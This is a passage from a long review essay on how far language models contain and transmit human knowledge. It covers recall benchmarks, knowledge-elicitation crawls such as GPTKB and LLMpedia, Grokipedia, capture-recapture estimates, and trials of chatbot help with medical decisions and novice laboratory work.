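These results matter for real knowledge because the models treated invented concepts much as they treated rare ones. Across models and question types, refusal rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with those for rare concepts and at 0.32 with those for common ones. So a model may answer a question about the duties of a Neeruganti as confidently as one about the Battle for Wagner. The person asking usually can't tell whether the model learned the answer or made it up, and a test designer can't either if nobody has recorded the facts.

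### Rare facts with two answers

Most tests of recall accept one right answer, but sources often disagree about obscure matters, and a model that had taken in what people have recorded would know about the disagreement. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, built a closed-book test of this called ElephantBench. They started from web pages that a standard quality filter rejects. A language model sorted the pages by topic and looked for pairs that gave incompatible accounts of the same fact. One page, for example, says that Mother Teresa was born on 26 August 1910, and another says 27 August. (She was baptised on the 27th, which may explain the second date.)

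GPT-5.6 Sol turned 4,127 such conflicts into 8,254 candidate questions. A second system then searched the web for independent, authoritative support for both answers, and human reviewers checked what it found. This left 1,094 questions. An answer that includes nothing false counts as complete if it gives every verified account and as partial if it gives only some. A "verified" account may still be untrue, since verification shows only that a reputable source gives it.

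The best of 32 models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, gave complete answers to 52.4 per cent of the questions and partial answers to another 45.3 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each gave complete answers to about 50 per cent. The top three models failed to give even a partial answer to fewer than 3 per cent, which might suggest that they have retained nearly everything, even from pages that developers discard.

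That conclusion would be wrong because of how Pan and colleagues checked the answers. They included a fact only if authoritative sources elsewhere on the web supported both versions of it. Fair marking required this check, but it removed every fact that appears only on one neglected page. Mother Teresa's birthday is well known, but the village irrigation rota from the earlier sections would have failed this check, so the test can't show whether any model can reproduce it.

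A partial answer may not always reflect a gap in memory, either. Pan and colleagues describe cases where a model gave both accounts when it answered directly, but left one out after reasoning about which was the consensus. Many people would prefer a single answer to a question about a birthday. In general, though, the pattern looks like the effect of repetition described in the last section. Models were more likely to give both accounts when more pages in the collection supported the less common one. They also gave complete answers more often for people, organisations and events (38.7 per cent, averaged over the models) than for consumer products (6.2 per cent).

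Reasoning helped some of the models remember. Turning it on raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 percentage points. Jung and Gonen mention one proposed explanation, that the text a model writes while reasoning helps it retrieve what it has stored. If so, a single quick answer understates what the weights contain. Taking the best answer to each question from any of the 32 models raised the complete share to 81.2 per cent, but no model gave every account on the other 206 questions. Because the models have different gaps, current AI systems together cover noticeably more than any one of them.

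### Leaks, wording and search

A test stops measuring coverage if its questions get into the training data. Suppose a model knows 40 per cent of a list of 6,000 facts, and a test asks about a representative 600 of them. If the model then trains on a web page with the test's answers, it may score 100 per cent, but learning those answers raises its coverage of the whole list only to 46 per cent. Its score is no longer a good estimate of how many of the other 5,400 facts it knows.

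The public questions and answers of Humanity's Last Exam have been online since January 2025, so they may be in the training data of any later model. Phan and colleagues keep a private set to check for this. A model that does much better on the public questions than on private ones of similar difficulty probably had the public ones in its training data, or its developers tuned it to them. To limit this exposure, Jackson and colleagues published only 600 of their 6,000 questions, chosen so that models score about the same on them as on the full set. The 600 can't replace the full set for individual topics, though, because they include only about 14 questions on each of 42 topics, which gives a margin of error of about 26 percentage points. Jung and Gonen can generate new invented terms whenever the old ones leak.

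Some changes in wording affect a model's answers much more than others. Pan and colleagues asked each of their questions in two ways, once with the subject's name and once with a description, such as "the Albanian-born Roman Catholic nun" who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Across eight leading models, the average difference in complete answers was 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. Changing whether a question presumed that something existed made a much larger difference to the models that Jung and Gonen tested. Changing the direction of a question also made a much larger difference in the experiments on the reversal curse, as did asking in English instead of a local language for some places. A test that asks each question only one way may therefore miss facts that a model could produce if asked differently.

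A test score means something different when the model can search for answers. *ReThinker* reports that Grok 4 scored about 25.4 per cent on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam. xAI, its developer, reported the same figure for the model without tools and 38.6 per cent when it could search the web and run code. Only the score without tools is evidence of what the model has absorbed, and comparing it with another model's search-assisted score tells us little.

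Phan and colleagues tried to make search less useful on their exam by removing questions that a model answered correctly only with search and whose answers were easy to find. This makes sense in a test of expertise, but it excludes the questions for which search helps most, so the exam understates what a system with retrieval can do. A model with web access may also find the exam's published answers, which can raise its score without any gain in knowledge or search skill.

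Search can also reduce guessing. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots often declined to describe an invented term after a search found nothing. They expect search to help less with rare terms that return a few results, and in languages where a search may find nothing about something real. In those languages, a more cautious system would wrongly deny knowledge that people have.

### What a near-perfect score would establish

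Phan and colleagues say that a high score on their exam would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not by itself show that a model could do research independently. The score could support a somewhat wider inference about coverage, because a model that can answer nearly all of a set of hard anatomy questions can very likely answer easier ones too. The easier facts appear in more documents. If the questions had not leaked, a near-perfect closed-book score on AA-Omniscience would be good evidence that a model had learned most of what English-language reference works contain on the test's 42 topics.

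The same reasoning does not support conclusions about facts rarer than those in the test. AA-Omniscience draws on authoritative publications, ElephantBench requires at least two sources for each fact, and Humanity's Last Exam requires an expert who can write the question in English. Each test leaves out most of the local, oral and bodily knowledge that critics such as Dennison and Collins have in mind, so even a score of 100 per cent on all three would not show how much of that knowledge a model has. Researchers can avoid choosing questions by asking a model to write down everything it can recall, as the next section discusses, but they still need something to compare the output with.

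A perfect score would not show that a model knows even the whole list. A model that answers all 600 randomly chosen questions correctly could still be missing up to about 0.5 per cent of the list, because a sample of that size has a 5 per cent chance of missing that many gaps entirely. On a list of ten million facts, 0.5 per cent is 50,000 facts. They might be scattered evenly across the subjects, or they might include everything on the list about farming in one district.

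## What comes out when a model writes down everything it can recall?

Every test in the last section used questions that somebody had chosen, so none could reveal knowledge nobody had thought to ask about. Knowledge elicitation avoids this problem. Software repeatedly prompts a model to write out what it can recall, and researchers count and check the output. The largest attempts come from a group in Dresden, which has used this method to build two databases and an encyclopedia from models that could not look anything up.

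### Starting from Vannevar Bush

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, described the method and called the resulting database GPTKB. It stores each fact as a triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Nelson Mandela, award, Nobel Peace Prize". The procedure works like this:

1. Put one named entity (a person, a place, a company or anything else with a proper name) in a queue.
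2. Take the next entity from the queue and ask the model for all the facts it knows about it, as triples.
3. Ask the model which of the objects in those triples are themselves named entities.
4. Add any new ones to the queue.
5. Go back to step 2, and carry on until the queue is empty or the budget runs out.
6. Merge the duplicates.

Hu and colleagues started with Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who in 1945 imagined a way of organising knowledge through links. In the first round, the model's answers about him included his affiliation with MIT and his birthplace, Everett, Massachusetts. Both have proper names, so the software added them to the queue. It would not have added a date of birth, because it drops dates at step 3. In the second round, the software queried the model about MIT, Everett and the other names from the first round. By the end of that round the crawl had reached Alan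 Turing, and one round later it reached Kyoto.

*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) reports smaller crawls restricted to ancient Babylon, in which the starting point made little difference. Ten crawls from ten different starting points resembled one another about as closely as ten crawls that all started from King Hammurabi.

The wording of the prompt matters more, because it partly determines how many facts the model lists for each entity. The prompt tells the model to expect 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects, and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones. In the first full crawl, which used OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, 860,000 of the 2.9 million entities had 10 facts and another 66,000 had 50.

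Merging duplicates is difficult because the model uses many names for the same thing. GPT-4o-mini used 788,000 different names for relations, including both "instanceOf" and "isA", and merging only reduced them to 567,000. The software treated two entries for people, such as "John F. Kennedy" and "John Fitzgerald Kennedy", as the same person if they had the same birth date, similar names and at least 30 per cent of their facts in common.

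### A hundred million statements

For the second database, *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time. The crawl took 18 days, cost $14,136 in fees, and produced 100 million statements about 6.1 million entities. The model could have produced more, because the researchers stopped the crawl after ten rounds with names still in the queue. The much smaller GPT-4o-mini had also produced about 100 million statements in ten rounds, so the total is a poor measure of how much either model knows.

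In an automatic check of 1,000 random statements against web search results, 75.5 per cent were rated true, 5 per cent plausible and 19.5 per cent false. Hu and colleagues also checked 100 statements by hand and found 75 per cent correct and 14 per cent incorrect. They could not judge the rest, mostly because parts of them made no sense. If three quarters of the database is correct, GPT-4.1 can state about 75 million facts without looking anything up, minus any duplicates.

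Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) examined the database more closely in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*. (Four of the five auditors had also helped to build it.) They found only 43 per cent of its entities in Wikidata. Most of the others are probably real, since web searches confirmed that 85 per cent of the entities exist. GPT-4.1 had clearly learned from Wikimedia sites, though. It listed file names for 37,000 logos, and Ghosh and colleagues think it memorised these names from Wikipedia or Wikidata.

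The content leans heavily towards the English-speaking world. About 91.5 per cent of it is in English, which is unsurprising because the prompts were in English. Americans make up 31.5 per cent of the nationalities in the database but 4.3 per cent of the world's population. For Indians the figures are 3.6 and 18.2 per cent, and for Chinese people about 1 and 17.6 per cent. A crawl in Hindi or Chinese might well produce different results. When Giordano and Razniewski repeated their Babylon crawl in ten languages, the number of entities ranged from 412 in Turkish to more than 11,000 in Italian, where they stopped the crawl before it finished.

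The database also records 1.16 women for every man, whereas Wikidata has about one woman for every five men. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that OpenAI deliberately corrected for bias. But the model gave a gender for only about 22 per cent of people, and it may mention gender more often for women, so the ratio doesn't show how many women it can recall.

Later rounds of the crawl reached more obscure entities, and fewer of them were in Wikidata, but the share of true statements didn't fall. This seems inconsistent with the evidence that models recall rare facts badly. It may be because the model selected which facts to state. It can state with little risk of error that an obscure village is a village and name the country, whereas a test might require the date the village got its first school.

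The audit also found signs of the reversal curse. If the database lists person A as married to person B, it should also list B as married to A, but it did so only 16 per cent of the time. Ghosh and colleagues took 100 of the one-way cases and asked GPT-4.1 directly for the missing statement. It answered correctly in 9 per cent, gave no answer in 13 per cent and made something up in the rest.

### An encyclopedia written from memory

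Few people read triples, so in March 2026 *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) applied the same method to whole encyclopedia articles. The model first writes an article about Vannevar Bush with links to other subjects. Software filters the links, and the model then writes an article on each subject that remains. Models from three families produced about 1.3 million articles. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote about a million, and Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 120,000 each. Filtering removed nearly all of the 70 million links in GPT-5-mini's articles, leaving about one million that led to new subjects. The University of Oxford alone appeared under more than 1,800 other names.

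To check GPT-5-mini's accuracy, Saeed and Razniewski randomly sampled 1,000 articles. Another model extracted up to ten claims from each article and compared them with a reference. Wikipedia covered 567 of the subjects. For the other 433, they searched websites they had rated for quality and found usable evidence for 311. The table compares their results with those for GPTKB v1.5. The last figure for the hand check is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

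| Statements checked | Evidence | True (%) | False (%) | Undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB v1.5, automatic check | Web search | 75.5 | 19.5 | 5.0 |
| GPTKB v1.5, check by hand | Not stated | 75 | 14 | 11 |
| LLMpedia, subjects in Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 68.4 | 1.2 | 30.5 |
| LLMpedia, subjects not in Wikipedia | Selected websites | 57.6 | 0.6 | 41.8 |

In September 2026 the same researchers published a guide to the finished site, *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), which concludes that "a model's dominant failure is silence, not error". "Silence" is an odd description, because the model made the claims and Wikipedia neither confirmed nor contradicted them.

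The low share of false claims also depends on how the checking worked. The judge could call a claim false only if the evidence explicitly contradicted it. This rule is sensible because Wikipedia leaves out many true things, but it means that an invented founding date for an obscure school counts as false only when the reference gives the real date. GPTKB's automatic judge had no category for missing evidence, which may partly explain why it called sixteen times as many statements false.

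The share of undecided claims grew as the crawl moved away from Bush. In articles one link away, Wikipedia confirmed 94 per cent of the claims and left 4 per cent undecided. Six links away, it confirmed 56 per cent and left 43 per cent undecided. The share of false claims never exceeded 2 per cent. Saeed and Razniewski take this to mean that GPT-5-mini has knowledge that the evidence doesn't cover. But the figures would be similar if the model made up more claims as it moved to subjects that few people have described. According to the September paper's own abstract, the evidence cannot distinguish long-tail knowledge from "plausible hallucination".

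The check against Wikipedia shows only that between 68 and 99 per cent of the claims are true, depending on how many of the undecided ones are. Some of the undecided claims are certainly true. Wikipedia supported four of ten claims about the annual meeting of a society for computational linguistics, and other websites supported five of the remaining six. But when Ghosh and colleagues collected 50 statements from GPTKB that they couldn't verify as correct, 32 had the wrong object, such as the wrong congressional district for William McKinley. If the same proportion held for the LLMpedia claims that Wikipedia didn't confirm, about 20 per cent of all the claims would be wrong. The models and the checks differ, so that isn't an estimate of the real error rate, but it shows how far the 1.2 per cent could be from it.

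None of the rates include the 122 sampled subjects that had no usable evidence anywhere. These subjects are the most likely to be invented, so the true rate may well be worse for the articles that nobody could check.

### Grokipedia

Grokipedia is much better known than LLMpedia, and it also consists of articles written by a language model. Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025. According to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), xAI presented it as a step towards "understanding the Universe" and as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. Musk promised "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". (On neutrality, the same study had four language models rate articles about members of governments, and they rated more of Grokipedia's as biased.)

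For *What did Elon change?* (2025), Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded nearly all of the 885,279 articles within days of the launch. Of these, 56 per cent carried a notice at the foot of the page saying that the content came from Wikipedia. On a measure of similarity in meaning, those articles scored an average of 90 per cent against their Wikipedia counterparts, and the others scored 77 per cent. Some articles without the notice also contained copied text, including one about an Indian power station that reproduced Wikipedia's mistake "Commissioned on 1996". *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) therefore treats the site as a generative layer on top of Wikipedia.

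Studies disagree about Grokipedia's other sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that it cited twice as many sources as Wikipedia. Nineteen of its hundred most cited sites were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's. But 5.5 per cent of its articles cited at least one site that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, about nine times Wikipedia's rate. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found that academic sources made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's, and a check of 200 articles on core topics, collected in September 2026, gave the same result. Both findings could be right, because Triedman and Mantzarlis counted the most cited websites across the whole encyclopedia, while *Epistemic Substitution* classified the citations in selected articles.

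Grokipedia can't be used to measure parametric knowledge, because the system may have taken a correct sentence from a document it had just read. xAI hasn't disclosed how it makes the articles, but Saeed and Razniewski found one whose published text included the system's instructions to a search tool. Other articles mixed up people with the same name, including three men called Martin Schmidt, which can easily happen when software combines several search results.

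Saeed and Razniewski also had GPT-5-mini write articles from memory on about 1,000 of Wikipedia's most edited subjects. When they checked claims from these articles against Wikipedia, they could confirm 86 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for Grokipedia's articles on the same subjects, even though Grokipedia's wording was about twice as close to Wikipedia's. But Grokipedia's articles were more than three times as long, and they checked at most ten claims per article, so the claims checked from Grokipedia may have been more obscure.

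### Estimating the total from the overlap

Saeed and Razniewski started all three models from the same subject, Vannevar Bush, and compared the first 120,000 subjects from each. All three lists shared 20,417 subjects, 7.3 per cent of all those listed. They conclude that the models contain substantially different knowledge.

Much of the difference may have other causes. Giordano and Razniewski ran the same Babylon crawl ten times with one model and the same settings. On average, two runs shared only a third of their combined entities, not much more than the 27 per cent shared by runs with different models. Some of the mismatches were only differences in wording. Of 1,060 entities in one run that had no exact match in another, 152 had a near-identical counterpart there. But others were real omissions. One run produced seven facts about the Celestial Bull, another run repeated them, and the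 other eight contained nothing about it. In LLMpedia, the researchers also stopped the Llama and DeepSeek crawls with hundreds of thousands of subjects still in their queues.

If one list misses so much, it is tempting to use the overlap between lists to estimate what all of them have missed. Ecologists do this with fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If 40 per cent of the second batch have marks, then the first batch was probably about 40 per cent of all the fish in the lake. For two lists with n₁ and n₂ items, of which m are on both, the capture-recapture formula is

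total = n₁ × n₂ / m

With two lists of 100,000 items that share 40,000, it gives 100,000 × 100,000 / 40,000 = 250,000.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an item more likely to be on the other. This assumption fails for models trained on similar text, because that text contains a great deal about Paris and very little about most villages. The table shows three imaginary worlds in which two models produce exactly the lists in the example. In these worlds, some items are so famous that every model lists them, and each model has the same small chance of listing any obscure item.

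| Famous items | Obscure items | Chance of listing each obscure item | Expected items on both lists | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250,000 | 40% | 0 + 40,000 | 250,000 |
| 25,000 | 375,000 | 20% | 25,000 + 15,000 | 400,000 |
| 37,500 | 1,562,500 | 4% | 37,500 + 2,500 | 1,600,000 |

The formula gives 250,000 in all three worlds, but this is correct only in the first. More generally, if item i has a chance pᵢ of being on each list, the expected length of a list is Σpᵢ and the expected overlap is Σpᵢ². The formula then gives about (Σpᵢ)² / Σpᵢ², which equals the number of items if every item has the same chance and is too low otherwise.

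The LLMpedia lists show this happening. Working back from the published overlap, the three lists contain about 280,000 different subjects, and an average pair shares about 34,000. The formula therefore puts the total at roughly 430,000, yet GPT-5-mini alone went on to write more than a million articles. A third list also makes it possible to test the assumption directly. Any one list contains about 28 per cent of the subjects on another, so if the lists were independent, it should also contain about 28 per cent of the subjects that the other two share. It actually contains about 61 per cent of them. (The shared starting point probably explains some of this, since all three crawls covered Bush's surroundings first.)

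Other errors push the estimate up. Two models rarely invent the same thing, so inventions make the lists longer without adding to the overlap. If 20,000 of the items on each list in the example were inventions, applying the formula to only the real items would give 80,000 × 80,000 / 40,000 = 160,000 instead of 250,000. Failing to recognise one item under two names also inflates the estimate. Nobody knows how far these errors offset the bias from similar training text.

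Even a perfect version of the formula could only estimate the number of items that the models had some chance of listing. It would leave out what elderly Neerugantis know about Bengaluru's lakes that nobody has written down, because that knowledge has no chance of appearing on any list.

### What elicitation misses

A longer crawl doesn't necessarily find more knowledge. In Giordano and Razniewski's Babylon experiment, GPT-4.1-mini ran out of new entities after about three hours, having listed about 1,700. Llama 4 Scout was still running after four days and had listed 440,000, but these included off-topic entities such as Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947, and many made-up catalogue numbers.

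Elicitation also leaves out most know-how. GPTKB's prompt includes an instruction to return nothing if the subject isn't a named entity, and LLMpedia's filter removes general terms such as "engineer" because they lead to thin, repetitive articles. Ghosh and colleagues sorted a random sample of GPTKB's entities by field and placed 60 per cent in the humanities and 24 per cent in the arts, but only 0.2 per cent in science and almost none in mathematics. GPT-4.1 can do a lot of mathematics, but the crawl was limited to named entities, which excludes topics such as long division.

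Procedures fit badly into triples as well. "Manioc bread, ingredient, cassava" is a good triple, but the instruction to let the grated root rest for two days before baking depends on what the cook has already done to it. A model might give the whole method if asked, and even adapt it to another variety of root, but neither ability would add to the count. Skills that a system shows only by doing something, such as clipping an artery or judging whether a driver is giving way, don't appear in written output at all.

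Finally, the software prompts the model about a subject only if an earlier answer has named it. A model may have learned a village's irrigation rota, but it will be asked about the village only if the name comes up in another answer, perhaps one about the district or a politician born there. Even then, the prompt suggests that 5 or 10 facts are enough for a place like that, and those may cover only the country, the population and the nearest town, leaving out the rota.

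## Does a system that holds knowledge also pass it on?

Passing on knowledge requires that somebody else learn it and be able to use it. Even if a longer crawl recovered the village's irrigation rota, correct in every detail, the fields would still go dry if nobody in the village learned from it when to open each gate. Coverage measures what a system can reproduce, so it leaves out whether anyone has learned it.

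### Large models as cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, group large models with writing, print and internet search, which let people use what others have found out. They also compare the models with markets, elections and bureaucracies, which condense what many people know into something others can act on. They argue that most debate about large models starts from a mistake, because people ask how intelligent the models are or how soon they will become autonomous agents.

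Prices are one of their examples. The price of flour reflects the harvest and the miller's wages, so a buyer doesn't need to know about either. But nobody could work out the harvest from the price. A large model likewise holds an incomplete summary of what people have written and can generate new text from it. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

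Shalizi, one of the four co-authors, expands on this in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). All technologies are cultural in the weak sense that people hand them down, but he calls a technology cultural only if it changes how people hand things down. Following the historian Jacques Barzun, he also distinguishes intelligence, which belongs to one person and dies with them, from "intellect", which is intelligence that people have stored in shared forms such as the alphabet. Millions of people who could never have invented the alphabet have learned it. Shalizi expects models to give people access to stored intellect, not to creative intelligence.

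In his 2026 talk, Shalizi argues that generative AI retrieves and recombines existing text by formula. Much of human culture is formulaic too, and people learn its formulas from tradition, so he concludes that generative AI is a mechanical form of tradition. He doesn't mean this as an insult, since formulas can be useful. The rigid formula of scientific papers, for example, helps readers find the part they need.

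Shalizi also says in the 2025 essay that large models have learned nearly all of these formulas, but offers no measurement. The claim is plausible because formulas are by definition repeated, and models learn best what is repeated in their training text. The claim doesn't extend to the facts that fill in the formulas. A model may be able to write in the style of a local history without knowing what happened in the village.

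Farrell and colleagues see a related risk that models could make culture more uniform, because they are most accurate about situations that are common in their training data. Someone who asks how to make manioc bread will probably get the method that most pages give, even if her grandmother's village did it differently. They add that developers could instead build systems in which several models represent different perspectives and debate one another.

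Their account is more convincing about where the models' knowledge comes from than about whether the models are agents. They concede that an artificial system could in principle perceive the world, act on it and revise its beliefs, but in 2025 they judged all such systems to be far from human abilities. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) still describes AI as a cultural and social technology, but also calls the same model "a new actor" that is rewriting the culture it summarises. James Evans co-wrote both papers. Whether a model is an agent matters less for transmission, since print has passed on a great deal of knowledge without being an agent.

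### Imitation and innovation

The ratchet effect depends on people both copying what others know and improving on it. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) predicted that language models would be good at imitation and poor at innovation. Imitation here means using or mildly extending what people already know, such as inferring that a taller ladder will reach a higher shelf. Innovation means going beyond existing knowledge, usually through contact with the world.

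To test this, they described tasks in which the usual tool was missing, such as drawing a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler (which people associate with compasses), a teapot with a round base, and a stove. In the innovation part they asked which object would do the job, and in the imitation part they asked which went best with the compass. They put each question to the models six times, once for every order of the three options. The table gives the percentage of expected answers.

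| | Goes best with the usual tool (%) | Would do the job (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude (2023 version) | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

Picking at random would score about 33 per cent. The oldest OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, scored far lower on the second question, so it must have favoured the wrong objects, presumably those that appear alongside the usual tool in its training text.

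*Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also describes a test of causal discovery. Children played with a virtual machine that lit up when they put certain blocks on it, sometimes one block and sometimes two together. Because the machine was new, nobody could have taught the children how it worked, yet four-year-olds found out by trying things. The researchers then described the children's trials to several language models, which struggled to work out the rule.

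Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, doubt that the tool test showed a special weakness in models. They point out that GPT-4 trailed the children by 9.3 percentage points, while the children trailed the adults by 10.5, and nobody concluded that children can't innovate. They wrote 20 new questions, each with four options, two of them misleading. GPT-4o scored 85 per cent when the prompt told it to assess each object, and people scored just under 86. When asked how to carry water without a glass, GPT-3.5 nearly always rejected a swimming cap because it keeps water out, while GPT-4o recognised that a waterproof cap could also hold water.

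With nine options, people still did better than GPT-4o, scoring 79 per cent against 71. Both GPT models also got a question wrong that 80 per cent of people got right, which was how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. The correct answer was a ruler. The models' answers rejected it as not sharp enough, which is true for cutting most things, and Gjerde and colleagues suggest that it may take handling such objects to know that a cucumber is an exception.

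*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), a harder and more recent test, at first seems to support Gopnik's side. It gave ten models about 14,000 household problems and asked which part of which object would solve each one. On average, the models chose the expected object 51 per cent of the time, but chose both the expected object and the expected part only 19 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 chose both 18 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the much smaller Qwen3-32B.

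But GPT-5.2 also wrote the catalogue of objects and uses that supplied the tasks and their answers. Its responses therefore differed from its own answer key more than 80% of the time, which suggests that many tasks have other reasonable answers, although the researchers tried to screen those out. The main results compare models only with one another, so they don't show how often people would agree with the key.

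The 2023 tool test no longer separates models from people as it once did, and the harder test doesn't yet show whether a gap remains. Gopnik hasn't changed her mind. According to its summary, *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) will explain "what AI still can't do". Even if she is right, a failure to innovate wouldn't count against coverage, which includes only what people already teach one another. It would matter when a learner's situation differs from anything in the records, for example if a cook has a variety of manioc that no article discusses.

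### Learning about texts and learning about the world

Yiu and colleagues think text gives a model other people's conclusions but no way to check them. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten hold the opposing view, described in the first section, that learning to predict text also teaches a model about the world.

The sceptical argument predates language models of this kind. Stevan Harnad called it the symbol grounding problem in 1990, and Guilbeault and colleagues say that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller sharpened it in 2020 with a thought experiment. An octopus taps the undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages that two stranded people send each other. When a bear attacks one of them, that person asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never encountered a stick or a bear. This is close to the task that Yiu and colleagues set,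 and a current chatbot would offer plenty of suggestions. The octopus had much less to learn from than a real model does, because people have written far more about bears and sticks than two islanders would.

A sensible answer about bears doesn't show that a model understands them. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) describes broad agreement that models predict language well, and growing agreement about their grammar, but leaves open whether they can serve as models of meaning. Researchers have looked for more direct evidence of understanding inside small models they train themselves.

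In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal state. When they altered that state to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. Learning to predict moves had therefore produced an internal model of the game, though Othello is a small domain with fixed rules.

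Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a more mixed result in 2024 from a model trained on turn-by-turn taxi routes in Manhattan. The model nearly always gave valid directions, but the street map implied by its answers included streets that don't exist. Closing 1 per cent of the real streets cut its success rate from nearly 100 per cent to about two thirds. Evidently, a model's picture of the world can be accurate enough for ordinary journeys but not for detours.

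All of this is consistent with the cultural-technology account, since an atlas is also a model of the world but not an agent. The disagreement is about how far a reader can trust such a model beyond what people have already done and recorded.

### When people ask for medical advice

A model can hold the right knowledge, and even apply it, without its user becoming better informed. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common complaints and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Participants imagined themselves as the patient, then chose a response and named the conditions they had considered.

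Three groups each used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. The trial took place in late 2024 and collected 600 answers from each group. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Stage | At least one relevant condition (%) |
|---|---|
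| Model answers alone, given the full scenario | 91 to 99 |
| Model mentions it while talking to a participant | 66 to 73 |
| Participant names it in the final answer | under 34.5 |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were about 1.8 times those of the people using chatbots. The models alone chose the right response 56 per cent of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2 per cent of the time, about the same as the control group. Random choice would have scored 20 per cent.

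Scoring may explain part of the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as right if it included any relevant condition, so a longer list had more chances, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But information was also lost at two points in the conversations. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out something the model needed, and only 7 of those users supplied more later. Even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, at most about half of the participants included one in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only a third were right, and the conditions participants named were right only slightly more often.

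The models sometimes made the problem worse by giving inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask. Doctors learn this skill, called taking a history, from other doctors. A model could probably describe it well, but in these conversations the models often failed to use it. Exam questions that supply all the relevant facts can't detect this failure. A model sometimes scored above 80 per cent on matching exam questions while the people using it scored below 20 per cent. Tests in which a language model played the patient didn't reveal the problem either, because the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, far more often than the real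 participants did.

All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests but say it's unclear whether real users would benefit. The participants also weren't ill, and people with a real headache might describe it more fully than people working from a script. Participants could consult the chatbot while answering, so the trial tested whether they used its knowledge in their decisions but not whether they remembered it the next day.

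### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much harder test of whether AI can pass on practical knowledge. They worried that AI might help novices acquire dangerous laboratory skills, since models already outperform experts on some written biology tests. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks without a teacher. Half could use the internet but no language models, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

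Only four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial couldn't have detected a moderate effect. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success to about a quarter, or they might have more than doubled it.

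The other results slightly favour the models. On the cell-culture task, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with models also got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

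Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60 per cent uploaded pictures for the model to analyse. Yet both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This fits Collins's point that people can't easily put bodily skills into words, because a video shows what somebody's hands are doing. By the last week, participants without models had become more confident that a model would have helped, while those with models had become less confident that theirs had helped.

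Participants' manual skill was only part of the difficulty. On one task the models often gave wrong specifics, so participants who asked for materials sooner were no more likely to ask for the right ones. The models therefore had trouble applying their knowledge to the task, as well as teaching it. The trial had no group with a human instructor, so it can't show how much of the failure a good teacher would have prevented. Its results also don't set a limit on what newer models, or people with more practice using them, could achieve.

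### Tutors

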